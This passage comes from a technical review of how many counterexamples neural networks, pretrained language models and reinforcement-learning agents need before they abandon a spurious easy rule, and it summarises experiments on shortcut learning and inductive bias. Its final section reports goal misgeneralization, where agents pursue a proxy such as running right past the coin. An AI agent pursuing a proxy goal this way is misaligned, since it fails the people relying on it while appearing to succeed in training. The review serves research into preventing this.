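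| ν | One layer, 50 symbols | One layer, 500 symbols | Three layers, 500 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3,680 | 11,127 | 792 |
| 10% | 2,664 | 7,912 | 550 |
| 25% | 1,420 | 4,321 | 399 |
| 50% | 306 | 576 | 367 |

A cue that is right 50% of the time carries no information, so the last row shows how long the exact rule takes to learn without a useful cue competing with it. With 500 symbols and one layer, a cue that was right 96% of the time made the exact rule take about 19 times longer to learn. More symbols also slowed learning, probably because each symbol appeared less often. All these networks were linear, with no ReLU or similar function between layers, and adding layers to them shortened the delay.

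In Chiang's task, the exact rule needs only one weight per symbol. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a case where the network has to combine input values to find the exact rule. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither value alone helps predict it. The third value matches the label except in counterexamples. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and sees new examples at every update, so memorising old ones wouldn't help.

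LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a network can still rely on the easy feature by the time a network without that feature would have learned the exact rule. At that point, its accuracy is close to 100% on regular examples and close to 0% on counterexamples. The easy feature gives the regular examples such large margins that they barely change the weights any more, so the exact feature almost stops growing. The theorem requires the share of counterexamples to shrink faster than 1/ln d as the input length d grows.

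A constant share ε of counterexamples changes this. In a simplified version with one neuron, the easy feature stops growing once the network gives its answer a probability of 1 − ε. The exact feature keeps growing, at a rate of 2ε(1 − ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε), and eventually overtakes it. If the exact feature starts at 0.01, the formula gives an overtaking time of about 13 for 10% counterexamples, 59 for 1% and 404 for 0.1%, where time is the number of updates times the learning rate.

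LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations of whole networks agree with this general picture. When the share of counterexamples was large enough, several neurons learned the exact rule around step 500 while others kept the easy feature, and the networks eventually classified both groups correctly. There is no proof yet for a whole network with a constant share of counterexamples.

The optimiser, the method that turns gradients into weight updates, can also change the order of learning. In linear networks with several layers, gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first and the others one by one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) contrasts this with an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of an update across directions. This version learns all the patterns at the same speed, so the weaker ones finish first. That removes one form of simplicity bias,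 but it may not make a network rely less on easy features, because earlier work cited in the paper suggests that faster learning can increase that reliance.

### Predictivity and availability

Size is only one reason a feature may be easy to learn. Hermann and colleagues generated data from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. They defined a feature's predictivity as the probability that its sign matches the label. They varied its availability, or how easy it is to learn, through amplification, which multiplies the feature's size in the input, and nesting, which passes it through random nonlinear layers that the network then has to undo.

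The core feature had a predictivity of only 90%, so neither feature gave an exact rule, and the best possible classifier could use both. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured shortcut bias, which is how much more a network relies on the shortcut than the best possible classifier does.

Nonlinearity and depth both increased the shortcut bias. When the features were equally predictive but the shortcut was 32 times larger, networks with ReLU or tanh neurons had a stronger bias than linear ones. When the shortcut was 64 times larger and had a predictivity of 85%, the bias of ReLU networks grew with the number of layers. In a test with images, ResNet-18 relied more on a large coloured circle than on a smaller square, even when the square's colour was more predictive.

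The two-feature model's bias is a temporary result of training, so it is consistent with the finding that linear networks were relatively unbiased in these experiments. A fully trained linear model can compensate for a feature that is 64 times larger by giving it a weight 64 times smaller. Hermann and colleagues' theory suggests that a nonlinear network can't compensate as easily. In an approximation for very wide two-layer networks, they prove that availability bias is absent with linear neurons and present with ReLU neurons.

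### What spare dimensions change

In the two-feature model, the model eventually relies on the exact feature because it has no other way to fit the counterexamples. The result is different if the model can memorise the counterexamples. Suppose each training example also has a private feature of size c that no other example shares. A weight on this feature changes the output for that example alone.

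The max-margin solution is now the one with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Using only the exact feature costs 1/b². Using the easy feature costs 1/a², plus 4/c² for each counterexample, because its private feature has to turn a margin of −1 into +1. The best solution mixes the two. If regular examples are plentiful, it gives the wrong answer on new counterexamples as long as the number in training is below

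(c²/4) × (1/b² − 1/a²).

For a = 2, b = 1 and c = 10, the model can memorise 18 counterexamples and still follow the easy rule on new items, but with 19 it follows the exact rule. Eighteen is 1.8% of 1,000 examples but 0.018% of 100,000. So after the first update the switch point depends on the share of counterexamples, while after unlimited training it depends on their number.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) simulated a similar model with 10% counterexamples. Without private features, the model learned the easy feature first and later moved its boundary to match the exact one. When it had private features, it memorised the counterexamples and failed on new counterexamples. Both versions fitted the training data, so training accuracy could not distinguish them.

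Nagarajan and colleagues describe a related effect in real images, which don't have neatly separate private features. A linear classifier built on the exact features of MNIST digits needs larger weights to fit more images. If it uses the easy feature for the images that follow the rule, the exact features have to fit only the counterexamples, which takes smaller weights overall. The max-margin solution therefore uses the easy feature even though the exact features could separate all the images. Using the easy feature reduces the weights more when there are fewer counterexamples.

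The description-length argument also favours a complex rule once a dataset contains enough counterexamples. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested this on a partly synthetic benchmark and found that neural networks switched between features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

### Do larger networks memorise instead of revising the rule?

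A larger network can memorise more, so it might be more likely to keep an easy rule. The best-known evidence for this comes from *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). They used the waterbird photographs, celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, and synthetic data. They divided each dataset into four groups by label and easy feature, and measured the test error in the group where a model did worst.

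| Dataset | Worst-group error, small model | Worst-group error, oversized models |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity portraits | 25.6% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Synthetic data | 28.5% | about 55% |

The oversized models fitted the smallest groups perfectly in training but did badly on new examples from them. In the synthetic data, 90% of the examples were regular, and raising that share increased the harm from model size. When regular examples and counterexamples were equally common, the oversized models did better than the small ones.

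Sagawa and colleagues explain this as a tendency to memorise as few examples as possible. In their synthetic data, however, the rival rule, which uses the core features, can identify the label at most 84% of the time because of added noise, while the easy feature is right for 90% of the training set. Of the 3,000 examples, a model that follows the easy feature has to memorise about 300, and one that follows the core features about 480. The experiment shows that a large model can learn the easy rule when it has fewer exceptions than its rival, but not that it would still do so if the rival had none.

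The results in the table also depend on how Sagawa and colleagues weighted the loss. They gave each group equal total weight, so every example in a small group counted for more. Without this reweighting, models of all sizes did badly on the worst group. When a small model can't fit every example, the extra weight shifts its errors away from the counterexamples. A model large enough to fit every example approaches the same max-margin solution with or without the extra weight, so reweighting no longer helps.

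Later work found that making networks larger was not generally harmful under ordinary training. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image and language networks of different sizes without reweighting. The larger networks did no worse, and sometimes better, on the group where performance was lowest. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) similarly found that, in a mathematical model of regression, greater size generally improved or stabilised performance on the smaller group.

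In large networks, removing examples that follow the rule works better than reweighting. Sagawa and colleagues cut each group of portraits down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. An oversized network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The smallest group kept the same examples and only its share of the data grew, so it already had enough examples for a large network to learn a better rule.

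More recent work supports memorisation as only part of the explanation. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that a small set of neurons strongly affects a network's training accuracy on minority examples but has little effect on the majority. However, LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that an easy rule can persist for a long time in a network that gains nothing by memorising. An easy feature can also be useful. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proved that, in its regression model, relying on a spurious feature can reduce the error on new data from the same source.

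### Rich and lazy training

A hard rule can become easier if the network learns new features for it. In the rich regime, training changes a network's internal features substantially. In the lazy regime, the features stay close to their random starting values, and training mainly changes how the network combines them. The starting weights, the learning rate and the scale of the output affect which regime a network is in.

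In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) compared the two regimes on a same-different task. A two-layer network received two lists of d numbers, each list standing for a symbol, and had to report whether the symbols were the same. The test used symbols that had never appeared in training, so memorising the training pairs was not enough.

Rich networks developed two groups of neurons. One group added the two inputs and favoured the answer "same", while the other took the difference between them and favoured "different". When the inputs are identical, the difference is zero and only the first group responds. When they differ, both groups respond, but the second has larger output weights and usually determines the answer. Tong and Pehlevan's approximate formula for rich networks gives about 97% accuracy after training on only five symbols,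 whatever the value of d. For lazy networks, their theory guarantees low error only if the number of training symbols grows with d².

They then added random noise to the inputs, so that even two copies of the same symbol looked slightly different. Unlike in random mislabelling, the labels stayed correct. They compared the networks with two ideal learners, one that assumed every test symbol came from the training set and one that allowed for new symbols. With enough training symbols, rich networks matched the learner that allowed for new symbols at every noise level tested. Lazy networks tended to level off at lower accuracy, though at higher noise they usually still beat the other ideal learner.

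Richer networks did not always do better. When the task was to decide whether two CIFAR-100 photographs showed the same kind of object, the richest network did worst, possibly because it overfitted the limited training data.

The same-different experiments had no easy rule competing with the exact one, so they can't show how many counterexamples a rich network needs. But they suggest a limit to Fazla and Hashemi's theorem and Hermann and colleagues' proof. Both use an approximation that describes lazy networks, in which a hard feature stays hard throughout training. A rich network can make the exact rule easier to use as it learns, although LaBonte and Muthukumar's model, which also learns new features, still learned the easy rule first.

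## How many counterexamples make a network trained from scratch move to a truer rule?

If the truer rule is as easy to detect as the approximate one, a network can switch to it after a few counterexamples. If the truer rule is much harder to detect, the network may stop using the approximate rule without fully switching to the truer one. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in 2020 and 2021 on networks trained from scratch (from random starting weights).

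### Ten symbols and a 2

Jha and colleagues gave networks sequences of ten numbers, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 and treated as arbitrary symbols. The correct answer was "yes" if a sequence had a certain exact feature and "no" if it didn't. The task had four versions, each with its own exact feature:

- the sequence contains a 1
- it begins with two equal numbers
- it begins and ends with the same number
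- it has two equal neighbours anywhere.

The easy cue was always the number 2. At first the training set held 100,000 sequences with both the cue and the exact feature and 100,000 with neither, so the rule "yes if there is a 2" was always right. The researchers then added two types of counterexample. Cue-only sequences have a 2 but lack the exact feature, so the answer is "no". Feature-only sequences have the exact feature but no 2, so the answer is "yes".

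The experiment used ten amounts of each type, from 0 to 100,000, in all 100 combinations. Each combination was run with four exact features and three seeds, and a few jobs failed, leaving 1,191 networks. Each was a small LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. The test sequences used symbols that were absent from the training data, so a network could not succeed by memorizing particular pairs of numbers.

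### What each type of counterexample rules out

The two types act differently because they contradict different rules. The table shows how four simple rules do on the four kinds of sequence.

| Answer "yes" if the sequence has | 2 and feature | Neither | 2 only | Feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a 2 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| the exact feature | right | right | right | right |
| both | right | right | right | wrong |
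| either | right | right | wrong | right |

Cue-only and feature-only counterexamples contradict the rule "a 2". Cue-only counterexamples also contradict "either" but fit "both", and the reverse is true of feature-only counterexamples. If a training set has only one type, two rules therefore fit it exactly, and adding more counterexamples of that type can't distinguish them.

The results fit this. In the version with equal neighbours, when the training set had only 0 or 10 feature-only sequences, adding cue-only sequences, however many, did not change accuracy on feature-only test items. The same held with the types reversed. Similarly, in a regression over all the networks, more cue-only counterexamples clearly improved accuracy on cue-only items (coefficient 0.37) but had no detectable effect on feature-only items (0.03). More feature-only counterexamples improved accuracy on feature-only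 items (0.46) and slightly reduced it on cue-only items (−0.14).

With the two hardest features, adding cue-only counterexamples eventually brought average accuracy to 100% on every group except the feature-only one, where it never became high. The "both" rule would produce this pattern. In runs without feature-only sequences, that rule fitted every training example, so the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that the networks failed to learn from their data.

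### Below and above one per cent

As the researchers added the first 2,000 or so feature-only counterexamples (1% of the training data), accuracy rose on sequences whose answer was "yes" and stayed flat or fell on those whose answer was "no". As they added more, accuracy rose on all four groups.

Jha and colleagues tested when the networks began to use the exact feature by comparing how often the networks answered "yes" to feature-only sequences and to sequences with neither the exact feature nor the cue. Both kinds lack a 2, so a network that uses only the cue would answer "yes" equally often to both. The gap between the two rates stayed flat in the first phase and grew in the second. The researchers concluded that the networks first changed their cue-based rule from "no 2 means no" to "no 2 means yes", and only later began to use the exact feature.

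The first half of that account is less convincing than the second. With 2,000 feature-only counterexamples, only 2% of the training sequences without a 2 have the answer "yes". A network that could detect only the cue would do best to answer "no" to all of them until feature-only sequences outnumbered the 100,000 with neither the cue nor the feature. Something else must have pushed the answers towards "yes". The researchers suggest a possible cause when they discuss a related result, in which cue-only counterexamples did harm if about 1% of the data was feature-only. A network with too few examples to learn the exact feature may pick up patterns that work only in training, such as particular pairs of symbols. If that happened here, the first phase is a side effect of memorisation and not a new rule about the 2.

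The turning point is also approximate. The researchers tested 1,000 and 2,500 counterexamples (shares of 0.5% and 1.2%) but nothing in between. Their curves average over all ten amounts of the other type, including those at which the network could not have distinguished the exact rule from the alternatives. The networks also trained for only about eight passes through the data. The two-feature model in the previous section needs a smaller share of counterexamples the longer it trains, so more training might have moved the turning point.

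### Twenty counterexamples or two thousand?

In earlier synthetic experiments from the same project, networks needed far fewer counterexamples. They moved to the general rule after about 20, whether those 20 were 1% or 50% of the relevant examples.

The two figures probably don't conflict, because the earlier experiments did not vary how hard the exact feature was. When later experiments varied it, networks learned to rely on the easiest feature, the number 1, even when the training set had only 10 cue-only sequences, one for every 10,000 with both features. When the exact feature was equal neighbours, even 100,000 cue-only sequences were not enough. The networks' answers no longer depended much on the 2, but they depended far too little on the neighbours, except in some runs that also had a great many feature-only sequences.

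The 2020 experiments can't settle whether the number or the share of counterexamples matters. Marty and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence, because they varied the size of the training set without changing its composition. They trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable cue. The networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was larger, although the share of misleading colours was the same.

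The description-length argument predicts this, because the list of exceptions gets longer as the training set grows, while the exact rule stays the same length. Marty and colleagues estimated the training set size at which networks should change features in a range of settings. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes at which real networks changed. Networks changed with less data when colour was a less reliable cue. But more data did not always lead networks to the rule a person would want. In a second set of experiments, the images also carried small watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, though only in the training environments. With enough data, the networks switched from using shape to using the watermarks.

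The number of counterexamples can't be the only factor either. In an experiment described in the previous section, duplicating the regular images made networks rely more on the cue, even though the counterexamples stayed the same.

### From 0 to 50% in a training set of fixed size

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, used the same ten-symbol task but kept the training set at 200,000 sequences by replacing sequences instead of adding them. Cue-only sequences made up 0, 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the set, and the set contained no feature-only sequences. The researchers trained LSTMs with three seeds and tested them on 1,000 sequences of each kind.

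When the exact feature was the number 1, the networks made no errors on any of the four groups once 0.1% of the sequences (200) were cue-only. With the harder features, the networks kept making errors on cue-only sequences until the share was quite large. When the feature was that the first and last numbers were equal, the networks failed to learn that this feature alone determined the answer, even when a large part of the data was cue-only.

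All the networks learned to answer "yes" to sequences with both the 2 and the exact feature, but those with a hard feature did not learn to do so when the 2 was missing. A network that answers "yes" to sequences with both and "no" to sequences with only the 2 must be detecting the exact feature, because both groups contain a 2. So a network trained with a high share of counterexamples could detect the hard feature and still require a 2. More counterexamples with only the 2 would not have corrected this, because nothing in the training data contradicted the rule that a "yes" requires both.

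Accuracy on cue-only items, taken alone, can show that a network has unlearned the approximate rule but not that it has learned the exact one. At the highest share, 50%, only a third of the sequences with a 2 have the answer "yes", compared with half at a share of one third. A network that could not detect the exact feature at all would therefore do best to answer "no" to everything, and it would get every cue-only item right.

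In these experiments, unlearning the cue and learning the exact feature are separate events. A network can stop treating the 2 as enough for a "yes" while it still can't detect the exact feature, or it can detect that feature and still treat the 2 as necessary. The easier the exact feature is relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples separate the two events, and with the number 1 they seem to coincide.

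Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, looked at unlearning inside the network. They trained LSTMs on a similar task with 1,000 symbols, in which the answer was "yes" if the first two numbers were equal, and varied how well the presence of a 2 predicted the answer. They then trained a linear classifier to tell from the network's last layer whether the input contained a 2. The weaker the correlation between the 2 and the answer, the harder the 2 was to detect. In another version, the answer was "yes" if either the first two numbers were equal or the input contained a 2, but not both. Here the 2 remained easy to detect even when it did not predict the answer on its own. A cue thus seems to become harder to detect in the network only if the right answer never depends on it.

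### How far to trust the bit counts

Lovering and colleagues define a feature's extractability by its description length, using the coding by prediction described in the section on thresholds. They retrain the network after each block of labels rather than after every label, and the first block holds 0.1% of the labels. Relative extractability is the number of bits for the cue divided by the number for the exact feature.

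| Exact feature | Bits (2020) | Bits (2021) | Relative extractability (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 280 | 290 | 1.26 |
| Begins with two equal numbers | 80,000 | 176,000 | 0.002 |
| Two equal neighbours | 250,000 | 242,000 | 0.001 |
| First number equals last | 120,000 | 398,000 | 0.001 |

In 2021 the cue took 360 to 420 bits. The gap between the number 1 and the other features is huge in both years, but the figures for the hard features are unstable. The hardest feature was equal neighbours in 2020 and equal first and last numbers in 2021. When Lovering and colleagues measured equal first and last numbers with another pair of groups, they got 607,000 bits instead of 398,000.

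Some of the figures exceed 200,000 bits, which is all it would take to list the 200,000 yes-or-no labels directly. The networks exceeded this because they overfitted the first small blocks and then made confident mistakes. A label takes 6.6 bits to encode if the network gave it a probability of 1%, compared with one bit at 50%.

So the bits can't be used to calculate a switch point for this task. Taken literally, they imply that equal neighbours are never worth learning from 200,000 examples, but some networks learned them when both types of counterexample were plentiful. The synthetic experiments are best seen as comparing one easy feature with three hard ones. They provide strong evidence that relative extractability matters, but little evidence about how fast the required share grows as the exact feature gets harder.

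These results also come from one small kind of network, one cue and three seeds per setting. Jha and colleagues found similar trends when they changed the layer sizes, vocabulary, sequence length and dropout, but they checked this with only one seed and only for equal neighbours.

### Do transformers need more?

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) ran the closest successor experiment, training transformers with at least five seeds per setting. Each feature in his data is a string of *d* bits. Its value depends on whether a hidden half of those bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings make harder features, so he can set difficulty by changing *d*, without estimating description lengths.

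In one experiment, an 8-bit feature was right for 85% of the examples, and a rival feature had between 6 and 12 bits. In some settings the rival was always right, so it was the exact rule and 15% of the examples were counterexamples to the 8-bit rule. With 80,000 or more training examples, both transformers and multilayer perceptrons learned to use the better feature in every setting. The 8-bit feature's errors included both false "yes" and false "no" answers, so this test, unlike the ten-symbol task, did not allow a "both" rule.

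Networks more often failed to use the exact rule when five easy features competed with it. Each easy feature was right 60% of the time, and the exact feature was always right. A majority vote of the five would be right for 68% of the examples, so about 2,500 of the 8,000 training examples were counterexamples to the vote. Transformers and perceptrons fitted about 99.9% of the training data, but they struggled to use the exact feature once it had 10 or more bits, or 14 or more when the easy features had only 2 bits each. When Paren trained networks on 8,000 examples of a single exact feature, they learned it reliably up to 16 bits. The competing features probably account for much of the difference, but they also made the input several times longer, which can itself make learning harder.

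When the supply of new examples was unlimited, which made memorising useless, the perceptrons improved and the transformers often got worse. Across the experiments, transformers coped better with unreliable features, while perceptrons coped better with complicated ones. The transformers also had about 35 times as many weights and a different learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

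Paren also found that more data can lower accuracy on new examples if training time doesn't grow with it. After 10,000 updates on a single 18-bit feature with no errors, transformers trained on 8,000 examples scored 75.7% on new ones, while those trained on 80,000 scored 50.1%, which is chance. With ten times as many updates, those trained on the larger set scored 100%. A network that fails to learn a hard exact rule may therefore need more passes through its counterexamples rather than more counterexamples.

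### When more counterexamples can't help

Counterexamples favour an exact rule only if the network's inputs show what that rule depends on. In *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the labels are correct but random errors flip bits in the inputs. As a simple illustration, suppose the answer equals the first bit, except that it is reversed when bits 2, 3 and 4 are all 1. "Copy the first bit" is then an approximate rule with a counterexample share of 12.5%. If each bit is flipped with probability *p*, and bits 2, 3 and 4 all appear as 1, the probability that they were all 1 before the errors is (1 − *p*)³. This is less than half once *p* is above about 21%, so the best guess for every corrupted input is to copy the first bit. No amount of such data would make the exact rule the better predictor in training.

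Peters and colleagues found that on randomly chosen rules, transformers usually came close to the best possible accuracy on corrupted inputs but gave wrong answers on clean ones. For a few special rules, such as the majority of five bits out of 20, the same rule is best for both kinds of input. On these, the median transformer did better at modest error rates than the best of 300 LSTMs. This is another reason not to assume that a switch point from the LSTM experiments applies to transformers.

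### A truer rule without any counterexamples

Networks can also move to a truer rule when no training example contradicts the approximate one. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. In English, "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb, would give "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the questions in training fitted both rules, so the share of counterexamples was zero.

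The networks also had to copy statements, and the researchers changed only those statements. When none of them had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", all 50 networks, each trained from a different random seed, followed the simpler rule on new sentences. When all of them had one, the networks strongly favoured the grammatical rule. In a second task, on verb endings, the researchers varied the share of sentences with such a clause, while every training example still fitted both rules. At 5%, most networks scored below chance on one of the two kinds of test sentence, but by 50% most succeeded on both.

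Qin and colleagues argue that sentences with a clause in the middle are hard to predict from neighbouring words, which pushes a network to track the structure of the whole sentence. If that is right, the copied statements worked by making the exact feature easier to extract. Jha and colleagues had similarly concluded from the ten-symbol task that when the exact feature is very hard to detect, making it easier to detect may achieve more than adding counterexamples.

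## How much contrary evidence do pretrained models and reward-trained agents need?

A network that starts from random weights has to learn both the exact rule and the features the rule depends on from one training set. A pretrained model already has many of those features. In pretraining, a language model learns from a large, general collection of text, usually by predicting missing or upcoming words. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. In tests where the exact rule is a point of grammar, models with more pretraining need fewer counterexamples during fine-tuning to learn it.

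### Twenty ambiguous tasks

The clearest measurement of this effect comes from *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, 20 yes-or-no tasks about English sentences. Each task pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, the answer is "yes" if the main verb ends in *-ing*. In training, every "yes" sentence also contains the word *the* and none of the "no" sentences do, so a model can answer every training example correctly by looking for *the*.

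The researchers then replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with counterexamples to the surface rule. Some counterexamples had only the linguistic feature and others had only the surface feature, so they also contradicted rules such as "yes if both features are present", which fitted the training data in many of the ten-symbol experiments.

The two rules disagree on every test sentence, so this is a reversed test set for the surface rule. The linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between a model's answers and the linguistic rule's answers. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic rule, −1 if it always follows the surface rule, and 0 if its answers are unrelated to either. If half the correct answers are "yes" and the model wrongly answers "yes" as often as it wrongly answers "no", the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so 75% accuracy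 gives 0.5.

Warstadt and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words. They pretrained three copies on each of four amounts of text and also tested the public version, which was trained on an estimated 30 billion words.

| Words in pretraining | Rule followed with no counterexamples | Share at which the linguistic rule starts to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | Switch still incomplete at 1% |
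| 10 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Sometimes linguistic, often surface | Already partway through the switch at 0% |

These ranges combine all 20 tasks, but results varied by task. In one, the linguistic feature was an irregular past-tense verb and the surface feature was title case, in which words start with capital letters. The public model needed ten counterexamples to adopt the verb rule, while models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100 to do so reliably. Models pretrained on 1 million words eventually stopped relying on title case but never adopted the verb rule. When the surface feature was the word *the*, the public model usually followed the linguistic rule without any counterexamples. Most models made little use of sentence length, even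 when it predicted the label perfectly.

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to detect linguistic features early in pretraining and learn to rely on them much later. Their evidence is a set of control tasks in which only one feature predicted the answer. Most models scored almost perfectly, and the researchers excluded results from those that failed. But a model can pass a control task and still find the linguistic feature harder to extract than capital letters. Longer pretraining may keep making the linguistic feature easier to extract, so models could come to rely on it without learning a separate preference for it.

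The rows also differ in more than the amount of text. The researchers considered smaller models for the smaller pretraining sets, to avoid overfitting, and the public model was pretrained on news and web pages as well as the books and encyclopedia articles used for the others.

### Five models and three points of grammar

Lovering and colleagues tested the role of extractability in the second half of their 2021 paper. They used four pretrained transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5) and an LSTM that started with pretrained GloVe word representations. The models had to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The 20 datasets covered three points of grammar, each combined with several easy cues.

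Words like *ever* normally need a negation in the right place. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not. If all the grammatical sentences in training contain *no* or *not*, a model can rely on the rule that a sentence with a negation word is grammatical. The second sentence is a counterexample to that rule because its negation word is in the wrong place.

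Each experiment started with 2,000 sentences, half with both the cue and correct grammar and half with neither. The researchers then added cue-only sentences at shares from 0.1% to 50%. They defined the switch point as the lowest share at which a model's F-score, which falls with both missed and false "yes" answers, exceeded 0.99.

The switch point tended to be lower when the grammatical feature was easier to extract relative to the cue. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, −0.58 for the LSTM and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the grammatical feature was easier to extract than the cue, T5 learned the right rule even with no counterexamples. The LSTM result is harder to interpret because that network could learn the grammatical feature in isolation in only 11 of the 20 datasets.

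These correlations probably overstate how well extractability predicts behaviour. The researchers measured the grammatical feature's extractability by training each model to distinguish sentences with both the feature and the cue from sentences with only the cue. The counterexamples teach the same distinction, so some correlation was almost guaranteed. The test sets also had no grammatical sentences without the cue, so a model that answered "yes" only when both were present would have scored 100%.

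Much larger shares of counterexamples can fail to teach a model the exact rule when the data is less tidy. Lovering and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which BERT was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It concluded that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words, even though 10% of the training pairs with this kind of overlap were counterexamples. BERT probably had the information it needed, since other researchers had recovered who did what to whom from its internal representations with over 90% accuracy. It may have failed because deciding what follows from a sentence involves far more than one point of grammar. Few of the counterexamples may have involved swapped words.

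### Running past the coin

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions and receives rewards instead of labels. An approximate rule is a habit that usually earns the reward, and a counterexample is a situation in which it doesn't. The agent's behaviour affects what it can learn from a counterexample. For example, if an agent is rewarded for touching a coin but never touches one in an unusual place, it gets no reward that would teach it to look for the coin.

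Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "run right" worked equally well. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. In another test, the agent could pass through the end wall, and it kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall.

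Agents ran past the coin much less often when it was randomly placed in 2% of their 100,000 training levels, or about 2,000 levels. They did so even less often when a larger share of levels had randomly placed coins.

The true counterexample share was lower than 2%, because an agent that always runs right picks up some randomly placed coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always at the end, and it collected 59.1% of randomly placed coins. If the other 41% or so contradict the habit of running right, 2% random placement gives a counterexample share of about 0.8%. This is an upper estimate because the agent also missed some coins by dying or getting stuck, and it is rough because the two teams scored their agents differently.

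Agents also collect some coins by accident, so the raw number of coins is misleading. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. An agent that ignores coins should do equally well whether or not it can see them, so only a difference from this baseline is evidence that it is looking for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues instead used a simple program that only moved right, jumped right or dropped right, and it collected 55.5% of the coins. The trained agent collected 3.6 percentage points more, which they suggest may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

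Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment at DeepMind in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). The agent trained with the coin at the end earned almost the same reward whether the test coins were visible or invisible. The researchers then spread the training coins evenly over the last 20% of the level, and the new agent could collect coins anywhere. In almost every training level, the coin was at least slightly short of the end, so counterexamples were very common but mild, and the result doesn't give a switch point comparable to the 2% figure.

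### Why the maze habit lasted longer

Mild counterexamples were less effective in a maze experiment. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then placed the training cheese at random within a region around the corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agent got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

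A likely reason is that cheese near the corner contradicts "go exactly to the corner" but not "go to the top right and look around". In CoinRun, an agent that misses the coin and keeps running to the right gets no reward, even if the coin was close to the end. How much reward an agent loses by following its habit in a counterexample may therefore matter as much as how often counterexamples occur.

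Shah and colleagues describe another habit that disappeared once training included enough situations where it didn't help. Their agent earned points for collecting apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. One agent trained on games of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present. Tested in games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps, which included time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200 steps.

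*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests methods that can train an agent more often on counterexamples that are rare in the original data. A second program selects levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that it earns much less than the best possible agent would. An agent with the wrong habit has high regret on levels that break the habit, so the program usually selects these levels more often than they occur in the original mix. In a maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, all these methods produced agents that looked for the cheese when only 1% of the original levels had it elsewhere, and some worked at even lower shares. Ordinary random sampling failed at shares where these methods succeeded, which suggests that the relevant share is the share of counterexamples in the levels an agent trains on.

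Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid using rewarded counterexamples. They gave their algorithm 50 levels with moved coins but no rewards from those levels. It produced two candidate goals, roughly "get the coin" and "get to the right", and a person could choose between them by comparing two pictures. After further training on the coin goal, the agent collected 71.7% of randomly placed coins, up from 59.1%. The method is promising because it needs very little human feedback, but the evidence comes from one game and the algorithm is proprietary.

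### Good and bad answers in the same training set

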